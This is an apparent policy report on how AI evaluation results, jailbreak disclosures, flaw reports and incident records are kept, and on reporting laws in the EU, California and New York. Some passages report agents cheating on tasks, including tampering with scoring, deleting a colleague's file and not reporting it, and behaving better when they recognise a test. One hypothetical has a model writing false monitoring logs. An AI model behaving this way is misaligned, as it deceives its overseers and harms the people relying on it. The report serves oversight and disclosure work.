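| At least one basic reproducibility field is missing | 96.5% (48,698) | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and specific measure |
| Only one party reported a result | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
| Organisations' scores differ by more than 5% | 51.9% (94) | 181 groups in which several organisations scored the same measure |
| Basic reproducibility fields filled by developers | 0.0% on average | 180 pairs that both developers and third parties reported |
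| Basic reproducibility fields filled by third parties | 16.6% on average | The same 180 pairs |

The first finding uses a low standard, because the basic fields for most tests are only temperature and length limit. For agents, they also include the plan and the limits of the run, both of which are missing from every agent result in the corpus. A record with all the basic fields may still lack the exact prompt.

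The second finding means that readers can rarely check one organisation's score against another's. Only about 900 pairs of model and benchmark have results from several parties, and Reuel and colleagues found a difference above 5% in 7.2% of them. This is lower than the 51.9% in the table, probably because most of the 900 pairs have no specific measure that two organisations both scored. Only 181 groups have such a measure, so at most 181 of the pairs can have one.

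Those 181 groups are not a representative sample of AI tests, since organisations tend to repeat popular ones. The threshold also does not account for chance. If two laboratories each drew their own 100 questions, and the model got half of all such questions right, their scores would differ by more than five points over 40% of the time. Laboratories that use the same fixed questions would see less random variation, so chance probably explains only some of the 94 differences.

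Some gaps between reported scores are too large to be due to chance. GPT-5's reported scores on MATH-500 range from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organisations. On MMLU-Pro, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" and the non-profit Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. But Meta released Llama 3.2 in sizes from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so these two scores may be for different models with the same label. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their software can similarly merge two different benchmarks if their names are ambiguous.

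### Missing records and unreadable ones

A temperature field in the audit may be empty because the laboratory never logged the temperature or left it out of its paper, which is a failure to produce the record. If the paper states the temperature in an appendix that the import software did not read, the value was lost through incompatibility. The field may also be correctly empty because some hosted reasoning models do not let users set a temperature.

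The audit's counts do not separate these cases, so 96.5% is not an estimate of what better formats could recover. The 0.0% for developers is especially uncertain. Developers often describe test settings in the prose of a system card, while the corpus draws on harness logs, leaderboards and direct contributions, so some settings that developers published may be missing from the corpus. An auditor could settle the question by taking a random sample of empty entries and searching the original documents by hand.

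There is better evidence that much of the missing information describing the benchmarks themselves exists. The median benchmark in the audit has three of its 28 descriptive fields filled (10.7%). Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have a benchmark card, a structured description that software compiles from papers and repositories. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a card are 93% complete and the others 11%. The software filled most of the fields without anyone running a new test, so much of the information was already public but scattered and in the wrong form. The benchmarks that still lack a card may be more poorly documented, which would make their fields harder to fill.

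Testers reported the scores in the LLaMA and perplexity cases, and readers could open them, but scores with the same name had different meanings. These cases therefore belong to neither group of missing records. The 94 conflicting groups probably include more like them, although mistaken identities and chance account for some of the conflicts.

The corpus is also a poor guide to the tests that matter most for safety. It overrepresents English-language benchmarks and leading models, and it omits results that nobody contributed or collected automatically. Developers are the only source for 15.1% of its results on agent benchmarks but only 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The safety figure may be too low, because developers run many tests of dangerous abilities on private questions and report them only in system cards. The corpus may therefore miss the results that outsiders are least able to check.

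### Disclosure standards for sensitive tests

The first version of STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard, covers developers' reports on tests of models' chemical and biological abilities. Developers who follow it describe the threat that a test addresses, how they built and scored the test, how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's full ability, and how people performed on the same questions. The human comparison can change the meaning of a result. A score of 60% on a virology test is worrying if specialists average 40%, but much less so if novices with a search engine average 80%.

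STREAM mainly helps human readers. Reuel and colleagues class it as a partial reporting framework, with no schema for the data from a test run, so two developers could follow it faithfully and still publish PDFs whose data no program can combine. Every Eval Ever has fields for temperature and length limit, but a regulator could not use them to judge whether a biology test resembles a real threat. A good record of a dangerous-capability test needs both kinds of information.

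Canada's industry department (ISED) published the Canadian AI Safety Institute's broader set of principles in *What information should AI evaluators share?* At a minimum, evaluators should state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest. They should also give confidence intervals in almost all cases. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model with 87 correct answers may be no better. For Tern-7B's 155 out of 500, the interval is roughly 27% to 35%.

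Under the principles, a public report should omit test questions that could help someone make a weapon, details of successful attacks on safeguards, and enough of the test set to keep future models from training on it. ISED describes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, who may need full details of a weakness to fix it. One test can therefore produce several correct versions of the same record.

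A common format should therefore not always treat an empty field as a defect. A regulator needs to know whether the evaluator deliberately withheld the questions or lost track of them, because it can ask for access to questions that were withheld. Every Eval Ever accepts results from private test sets, but readers cannot rerun these tests and have to rely more on the description. ISED recommends that evaluators who withhold a dataset explain how they built and validated it. It also supports report templates as long as they stay flexible, since rigid rules could encourage gaming or limit innovation.

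### One tester for every model

Instead of joining many organisations' records, one outside tester can run every model itself. The security company Gray Swan takes this approach with its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. Gray Swan writes the tests, runs new models on them and publishes the results. In early December, the site had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models.

One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the scoring program. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with each variant repeated five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. Across the 20 models tested, cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2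 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

This approach avoids most of the problems that made LLaMA's two scores differ. The scenarios, the definition of cheating and the scoring are the same for every model, so readers can compare the rates directly. A gap as wide as 0.8% to 62.8% is very unlikely to come from chance. But GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model from OpenAI, scored 1.1%, which is too close to Astra's 0.8% for 25 scenarios to show which model cheats less. The published figure is also an average, so 0.8% could mean a 20% cheating rate in one scenario and none in the other 24, which would matter to a company whose work resembles that scenario.

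Results from identical tests may not be comparable across models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran a scenario designed to tempt models into cheating, with and without a line in the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. If they hold up, scenarios that look like tests will make models that can recognise them appear better behaved than they are, and a common format would not reveal this.

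A single tester also has limited capacity. Gray Swan had cheating rates for only 20 of its 78 models and results on chemical misuse for 54. Among its newest reports, the one on GPT-6.2 Astra had 16 results and the one on Gemini 4 Neon had eight. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, as ISED advises, so that they stay out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from rerunning the tests to look for mistakes.

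A second tester could check the first, but the two would need compatible records. AISI counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. It uses another model to find these cases and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because that model may miss some. Gray Swan's definition also covers reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, even if no rule explicitly forbids this. Two accurate cheating rates for the same model could therefore differ, much as LLaMA's MMLU scores did.

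Unreleased models are the largest gap. Gray Swan's tracker covers models only after release, when the developer has already decided they are safe enough to publish. It does not cover models used only internally or versions with their safeguards switched off. AISI tested OpenAI's models without their cyber safeguards, which outsiders using the public product cannot do. For these models and versions, regulators depend on records from the developer and the few testers it admits, and they still have to work out whether one organisation's results mean the same as another's.

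## Reports of flaws that affect several developers' models

A test score describes one model, but many models can share the same flaw. The best-known kind is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Developers train their models in similar ways on overlapping data, and a jailbreak that works on one company's chatbot will often work on a competitor's. A flaw in one model can also recur in dozens of products and services built on the same technology, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

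Each developer has to fix the flaw in its own models. When many programs use the same faulty software component, its maintainer can fix it and everyone else can install the new version. Competing language models have no such shared component. If Anthropic trains a filter to catch a jailbreak, Google's and OpenAI's models remain as vulnerable as before, and those companies may not know they have anything to fix.

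The word "universal" causes confusion because it has two meanings. Longpre and colleagues use it for flaws that affect many companies' systems at once. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) uses it for a jailbreak that works on a wide range of harmful requests, even if it works on only one model. A developer that receives a report of a "universal jailbreak" therefore cannot tell from the label whether anyone else needs to know.

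### Reporting one jailbreak to five developers

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that makes five developers' models give dangerous help with chemical weapons. Developers do not forward such reports to each other by default, so the researcher has to contact all five. The table shows the reporting routes that Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026.

| Developer | Route for a weapons-related jailbreak | Main obstacle |
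|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bug bounty, a programme that pays for reports | Researcher must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI | Bug bounty | The same |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form inside the product | No place to describe the method, and no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Email address | No assurance of a reply |
| Meta | None identified | Jailbreaks fall outside its vulnerability programme |

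The non-disclosure agreements may be a bigger obstacle than the forms. They cover everything a researcher submits to the two bounties, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it unclear whether the agreements allow the researcher to warn a second developer. Someone who reports to OpenAI first may therefore no longer be free to tell Google. Anthropic's separate programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 lets anyone submit a report without signing an agreement, and explicitly allows researchers to report the same jailbreak to other affected companies.

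In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence of a jailbreak that produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. One unanswered email does not establish a pattern, and both authors work with people who find jailbreaks, so they have an interest in easier reporting. But *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of 264 AI companies, found that only 64% had any channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities. A common form cannot help researchers report flaws to companies that have no channel for receiving them.

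### Twelve reporting systems

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security organisations and public databases. The shortest form has seven fields and the longest, from the non-profit MITRE, has 53. Some systems accept only security vulnerabilities, some only incidents, and others both. Google sorts prompt attacks into four categories, and its vulnerability programme accepts reports in three of them.

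Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Eight, including Anthropic's, Google's and one of OpenAI's two, have a process for coordinating with other organisations, but the researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

The forms also sort flaws differently. OpenAI's security form has categories for types of flaw, while its form for harmful content has categories for types of harm. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon, which has coordinated repairs among software companies since 1988, has no such categories in its form. A researcher who copies a report from one form to another may therefore have to reclassify the flaw.

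The field counts roughly measure the work of reporting one flaw to three developers and CERT/CC. The counts include ranges because some fields appear only after certain answers.

| Form | All fields | Required fields |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9–20 | 5 |
| Google | 10–12 | 8–9 |
| OpenAI (security form, on the platform Bugcrowd) | 7 | 4 |
| CERT/CC | 23–29 | 13 |
| All four | 49–68 | 30–31 |
| One shared form (FLARE-AI) | 17–30 | 6 |

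Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more, though they did not time anyone doing it. A single shared form would cut that time by more than half, and the saving would grow with every extra recipient.

Field counts can overstate the work of reporting a flaw to several developers, because a researcher can write the description of the flaw, usually the hardest part, once and paste it into every form. They can also understate the work, because they leave out the time it takes to find each form, read its rules and negotiate an agreement. Longpre and colleagues opened the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, and some may have changed since.

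Most forms omit some useful details. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or other companies' products. A developer needs to know which of these a flaw affects, but most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms include a question about whether the researcher has published the flaw or is about to. Recipients consider this information critical for deciding what to fix first.

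### How FLARE-AI works

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source website, so that a researcher can describe a flaw once and send the report to everyone affected. It accepts any flaw or incident in any general-purpose AI system. The process has eight steps, beginning with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

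If the answer to the third question is yes, the website directs the researcher to the proper authorities and does not take the report, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. The website uses the first two answers to sort other reports into real-world incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards. For example, a jailbreak that an attacker could use but that has not yet caused harm is a vulnerability.

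These answers also determine which fields appear next. Questions about an attacker's resources and aims appear only if malicious use is plausible. Once the researcher selects the affected systems, the website links to the policies that the flaw may violate. The researcher can stop after the six required fields or fill in up to 30.

The website then produces a file in JSON-LD, a format that attaches published definitions to its labels so that different programs can interpret them the same way. The researcher can download the file without leaving a copy on the server. Finally, the software suggests recipients based on the answers. If the researcher has named Claude and Gemini, for instance, it suggests Anthropic and Google, along with suitable security organisations and databases. The researcher then chooses the recipients.

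A sample report from Longpre and colleagues, on extracting confidential information from OpenAI's models, lists only GPT-3.5-Turbo in the field for affected systems, but its free-text description also mentions two older models, ada and babbage. A program that searched only that field would miss both. The omission would be more serious if the extra models belonged to another developer, because the software uses this field to choose who receives the report.

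### Short forms and triage

The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The others came from security organisations, incident databases, bug-bounty platforms and similar groups. Some security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found before.

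Researchers who submit reports asked for a short form and warned that too many required fields would discourage reporting. The people who receive reports wanted enough detail to decide how urgent each one is and which team should handle it. As a compromise, the form has six required fields, a longer optional path, and an "unknown" option for researchers who cannot identify the exact model.

Under this compromise, the steps to reproduce a flaw are optional, so a developer can receive a valid report that does not contain enough information to confirm the problem. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that some recipients will need to follow up. That may be impossible if the researcher is anonymous, and five developers that receive the same incomplete report may each send the researcher the same questions.

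Easier reporting could also bring in more reports than recipients can handle. Security researchers in the consultation warned about near-duplicates that differ only in a few words of the prompt, and suggested software that compares reports by meaning. *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026) reports a similar concern from Rumman Chowdhury of the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, who expects many of the reported issues to be minor.

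### Who receives the reports

FLARE-AI launched as a demonstration on July 1, 2026. Zhu and colleagues wrote that delivery was "not fully active" and that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI helped with the design, but their security teams do not necessarily accept FLARE-AI reports.

Carnegie Mellon University names CERT/CC as one recipient of FLARE-AI reports, which it takes through its VINCE platform. CERT/CC's experts review each report and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it with the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also issue a CVE identifier, a standard reference number for a vulnerability.

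FLARE-AI would save a researcher little form-filling, because CERT/CC is the only one of the four recipients in the table connected to it. The researcher would still have to fill in the three developers' own forms, which have 26 to 39 fields in total. Adding FLARE-AI's 17 to 30 fields makes 43 to 69, about as many as without FLARE-AI. The researcher would save more work if CERT/CC contacted the developers, but could get the same help by filling in CERT/CC's own form. For now, FLARE-AI is probably most useful to people who do not know where to report a flaw. Many of the AI researchers the team spoke to were unaware of the existing channels, and the website lists 15 of these channels with advice on when to use each.

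Longpre and colleagues have not measured whether FLARE-AI gets flaws fixed faster, and they leave its effect on reporting rates, triage and coordination to future work. They cite research on ordinary software which found that vulnerabilities were repaired faster when outsiders disclosed them, but that research concerns disclosure, not the use of a common form. A direct test would compare how long developers take to confirm and repair similar flaws reported through FLARE-AI and through separate forms.

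Developers who receive the same report also need to coordinate their repairs. If one of five developers finishes early and publishes the details, attackers can use them against the other four. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center to route standard reports to everyone affected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would also grade each jailbreak, notify all affected developers at once and set a limited period of secrecy for repairs. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June 2026 would give part of this work to the government. According to Knight, it would require NIST to develop standards for reporting AI flaws and maintain a central database.

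### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Developers can also warn each other directly. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by large AI developers, arranged an agreement for this purpose in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, sharing is voluntary and restricted to members. The Forum's executive director listed six members in testimony to Congress in June 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026).

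Members of the Frontier Model Forum can share three kinds of information: flaws, including jailbreaks; threats, such as signs that someone is trying to break into a developer's systems; and dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of this information, among them testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. All nine are tied to safety or security, so a member may not use a competitor's report to improve its products in other ways.

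The Forum also set up legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law. These remove much of the legal doubt that can stop its six members from forwarding flaw reports, but they do not cover SpaceXAI or any other developer outside the group. In the example of the chemical-weapons jailbreak, Anthropic could warn Google, Meta and OpenAI through the Forum, but the researcher would still have to rely on SpaceXAI's email address to reach that company.

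Outsiders know little about how much the Frontier Model Forum's members share. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum's May account adds that the information led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms. Neither gives the number of reports, how long they took to arrive or an example of a fix. The agreement is not public either, according to *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online comment whose writer tried to learn how the Forum enforces it. The published evidence is consistent with members exchanging warnings every day or only a few times a year. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked the Forum to disclose how much members use the channel, which it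 could do by publishing yearly totals without revealing any jailbreaks.

The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading developers and to explore sharing with governments. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that another industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, announced plans in August for a second channel, the Shared AI Findings Exchange. The Forum says it wants its sharing to be interoperable with other initiatives, but its public accounts do not describe a format for the reports members exchange.

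### One jailbreak, several severities

Developers that receive the same report may disagree about how serious the flaw is. Each grades jailbreaks by its own rules, which are often unpublished, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that a flaw one company gives its top rating might barely concern another. Anthropic has published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that it worked on with other companies. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating depends on how much the jailbreak lets attackers do beyond what their existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover.

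In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a severity rating modelled on CVSS, the scoring system for software vulnerabilities. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). These are similar to three of Anthropic's four criteria.

Even with a shared scale, one jailbreak can correctly receive several ratings. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability from 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before any other tool could have done so would have been severe, but one that did so today would rate 0 because every scanner already detects it. Ratings can also differ between models on the same day, since a jailbreak might get expert help from a strong model and nothing beyond a public manual from a weaker one. FLARE-AI's sample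 report has one overall severity value, "high", which is enough for a flaw in a single model. A report that goes to five developers needs a separate rating for each affected model, or at least the evidence each developer needs to work out its own.

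## Incident databases and legally required incident reports

Most incident records describe something that has already gone wrong, unlike flaw reports, which describe something that could. Most incident records available to outsiders are in public databases built from news stories. In a few places, developers must also report serious incidents to governments, under laws that define "incident" differently from the databases and from each other.

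### Three public databases

The best-known collections are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The table draws on two comparisons. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) examines AIID and the OECD monitor, and *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) examines AIID and AIAAIC.

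| | AIID | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | An alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system | A sudden event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm; also controversies | Incidents, where AI leads to one of a list of harms; hazards, where it plausibly could |
| Source of cases | Volunteers submit articles and editors review them | Anyone can submit a case and editors review it | Language models sort stories from a news platform |
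| Size | 1,460 incidents (2026) | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues (September 2024) | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (2026) |
| Access | Weekly download of the whole database | Online spreadsheet; details of harms for paying members only | Up to 100 results at a time |

The OECD monitor lists about six times as many incidents as AIID, partly because it counts some events more than once. Its software groups stories that appear within four days of each other, so a lawsuit filed months after a death can be counted as a second incident. It also includes trend stories that describe no particular event. AIID's editors filter these out more carefully, but their coverage depends on what volunteers happen to read. By May 2024, four named people had submitted about half of its incidents, and the most common sources were American and European news outlets.

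AIAAIC has the loosest scope. It includes smog from the gas turbines at an xAI data centre, which Agarwal and Nene say should not count because no AI application caused it. They also doubt that a copyright lawsuit over training data meets the OECD's definition. But the OECD's 2024 definition explicitly covers breaches of intellectual property laws, so the lawsuit may well qualify. So even careful readers who use the same definition can disagree about a case.

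### Six shared fields

Agarwal and Nene found that only six of the 19 distinct fields in AIID and AIAAIC were compatible: identifier, title, description, date, deployer (the organisation using the system) and developer. AIID had one other field, for the people harmed or nearly harmed. AIAAIC had 12 others, including country, sector, technology and purpose.

A second paper by the same researchers, *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), counts five shared fields because it treats AIAAIC as having no incident summary. However, it also lists an AIAAIC column called "Description/links", and the count would be six if that column qualifies as a description.

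Both counts date from 2024, and neither includes the optional classification schemes that AIID hosts, some of which sort harms in detail. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of these schemes covers the whole database. An analyst combining every entry in both databases therefore probably still has little more than the original six fields to work with. One of those, the identifier, does not help identify duplicates because each database numbers its own cases.

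### Counts and rates

The two databases share no identifier for incidents, so a program cannot directly count the different events they contain. In May 2024, AIID had 657 incidents and AIAAIC had 905. If each event had at most one entry per database, together they covered between 905 different events, if AIAAIC had every AIID case, and 1,562, if they had none in common. There was some overlap, since AIAAIC had submitted 25 of AIID's cases. An analyst could narrow the range by comparing titles, dates and company names, but would have to judge each uncertain pair.

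Mengesha and colleagues show how much such judgements matter. They searched for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. A language model found 77 matching entries for 2025 in the OECD monitor. After the team removed duplicates and trend stories, three individual cases remained. A similar search of AIID produced 12 matches, six of which were individual cases. AIID, the smaller database, had more usable cases, although the two searches used slightly different filters.

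There is also no agreed way to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model causes across many people. Two databases with identical fields could therefore use different counting rules and publish totals that cannot be compared.

A rate by sector is even harder to calculate. AIAAIC puts 9.5% of its incidents in the automotive sector, but AIID has no sector field. An analyst could guess that most of the 39 AIID incidents involving Tesla concern cars, but could not reliably guess the sector of incidents involving a company like Google. Even with sector labels, the analyst would have to divide the number of incidents by exposure, meaning how often people use the systems in ways that could lead to the harm.

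Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbot users in the United States sought support about self-harm in 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot responded badly in an estimated 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harmful conversations increased by two-thirds, while their share fell from 60% to 33%. These estimates apply OpenAI's published figures to every company's chatbot, and the team's own model gives only a 59% probability that use rose while harm per use fell. Still, they show why a rising incident count doesn't establish that AI systems are becoming more dangerous. Better formats would not supply the number of conversations, which only the companies know.

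### The OECD's 29 criteria

In 2025, the OECD published a common framework of 29 criteria for reporting AI incidents. Sidhu and colleagues compared it with the European Commission's reporting template and a proposal from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The OECD criteria include whether the AI system directly caused the incident or contributed to it, and whether people misused the system or relied on it too much. They also cover how autonomously the system worked, whether several systems interacted, and which groups were affected, such as children or businesses.

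The Commission's template focuses on identifying the product, with entries for its EU database number, serial number and software version. Companies also describe what went wrong and the likely cause, but give the root cause later, in a final report. The template has separate entries for when an incident started, when it ended and when the company detected it, but does not define them. One company could therefore give the date it repaired the system as the end date, while another gives the date the harm stopped.

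California's form can be much shorter. Under the statute, as published by CounselStack, a report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A completed OECD report would probably contain most of this, but not an explanation of why the incident qualifies under California law.

Organisations have so far adopted the OECD's definition more readily than its full list of criteria. The OECD monitor uses the definition, and CSET's proposal builds on it. The European Commission (2025) says in its draft guidance on reporting incidents with high-risk systems that it seeks to align with the OECD framework "wherever possible". But neither the EU nor California has adopted the 29 criteria as its reporting form, so a developer that reports to both has to write two reports.

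### Reporting duties in the EU, California and New York

The EU's AI Act contains two separate incident-reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, which California defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

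| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Start date of August 2026, but the main high-risk rules begin later |
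| AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| RAISE Act | The same as SB 53 | 72 hours | Begins on January 1, 2027 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed who receives some Article 73 reports but kept the same deadlines. Providers normally report to the authority in the country where the incident happened. Under the Omnibus, they report to the EU's AI Office instead if they built the system on their own general-purpose model, or if it is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office then passes the information to the authority in the provider's home country. Some systems are exempt from this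 change, including those in products that have their own EU safety rules.

The Omnibus also postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not change Article 73's start date, so the reporting duty formally began before the rules that define which systems are high-risk. The Act generally exempts systems already on the market when the main rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Article 73 may therefore produce few reports before December 2027.

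SB 53 has four triggers, which Sidhu and colleagues set out in full:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. An analysis for the California Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
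3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth trigger requires no actual harm. New York's original bill instead defined incidents in terms of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. In 2026, the state amended the law to align with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The reporting deadlines still differ: 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary.

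### Two events under seven definitions

Two hypothetical events show how much these definitions differ. In each, a California developer learns of the event on January 10, 2028, when all four duties should apply.

In the first case, a frontier model doing ordinary programming work inside the company writes false entries in the log that staff use to monitor it. An engineer notices the next day, and nobody is harmed. In the second case, a man in Lyon asks the company's general-purpose chatbot about his heart medicine, takes the dose it recommends and dies. A newspaper reports the death.

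| Definition | False log entries | Death in Lyon |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Possibly, if editors consider it a near harm | Yes |
| AIAAIC | Only if it becomes public and could cause harm | Yes |
| OECD monitor | Not an incident, but possibly a hazard if the news covers it | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No | Only if the chatbot counts as high-risk; due by January 20 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | No | Yes, if the model behind it has systemic risk; no fixed date |
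| SB 53 | Yes, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk; due by January 25 | No |
| RAISE Act | Yes, on the same condition; due by January 13 | No |

The company may have to report the deception in California and New York but not in the EU, and the death in the EU but not in either state. SB 53 does not cover the death because no one tampered with the model's weights, the developer did not lose control of the model, and a wrong dose for one man does not meet the law's definition of a catastrophe. In a similar real case, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU, but California officials considered it below their threshold.

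Both answers also depend on the developer's judgement. The developer has to decide whether the false log entries show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it may be the only party that knows about them. It also has to decide whether the chatbot's answer led at least indirectly to the man's death, which may be hard to establish if he was already seriously ill.

The EU could still learn of the deception without an incident report. Under its code of practice for general-purpose models, which defines near misses, developers should judge whether a near miss seriously undermines their safety case for the model. If it does, the information would probably reach the AI Office in an updated safety document.

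If the governments added up their reports, the total would mix different kinds of event. They could exchange the individual records instead, but outsiders may never see them. According to McGuireWoods (2025), California will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, starting in 2027. If this information leaves out dates and developers' names, researchers will be unable to match the state's reports to entries in AIID. In the EU, national authorities must forward Article 73 reports to the Commission, whose AI Office also receives the Article 55 reports. The Commission will have both sets, but Mengesha and colleagues note that no rule requires it to combine or publish them.

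### Places with no reporting duty

In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) looked for rules on reporting serious AI incidents in 20 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Ten had no reporting duty of their own. Eight of these had no duty at all: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. The other two, France and Germany, had only the EU's.

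Reporting duties in the other jurisdictions are often weak or partial. The researchers found 27 provisions that impose or recommend some form of reporting, and 19 of them state no consequence for failing to report. Only six set a deadline in hours or days. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions has a binding requirement in force for providers of AI models or systems to report serious incidents.

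Some countries route AI incident reports through systems built for other purposes. South Korean guidelines ask financial companies to report certain AI incidents to their financial supervisor, but the country's general AI law creates no reporting channel. Two Indian provisions use the country's six-hour notification system for cyber incidents. Even a serious AI failure may not trigger a report in such systems if it involves no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment.

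When no law requires an incident report, the report may never be written, and a common format cannot fix that. Gaps in legal reporting duties can therefore cause a greater loss of information than differences in format.

The mapping counts jurisdictions and provisions, so it does not measure the size of that loss, and a small country with no reporting duty may have few incidents. It excludes the United States and China, where developers build most of the leading models. It also covers only rules relevant to general-purpose AI, so it can miss older duties to report some of the same events, such as harm from medicines. The death in Geneva could still enter all three public databases through a newspaper story.

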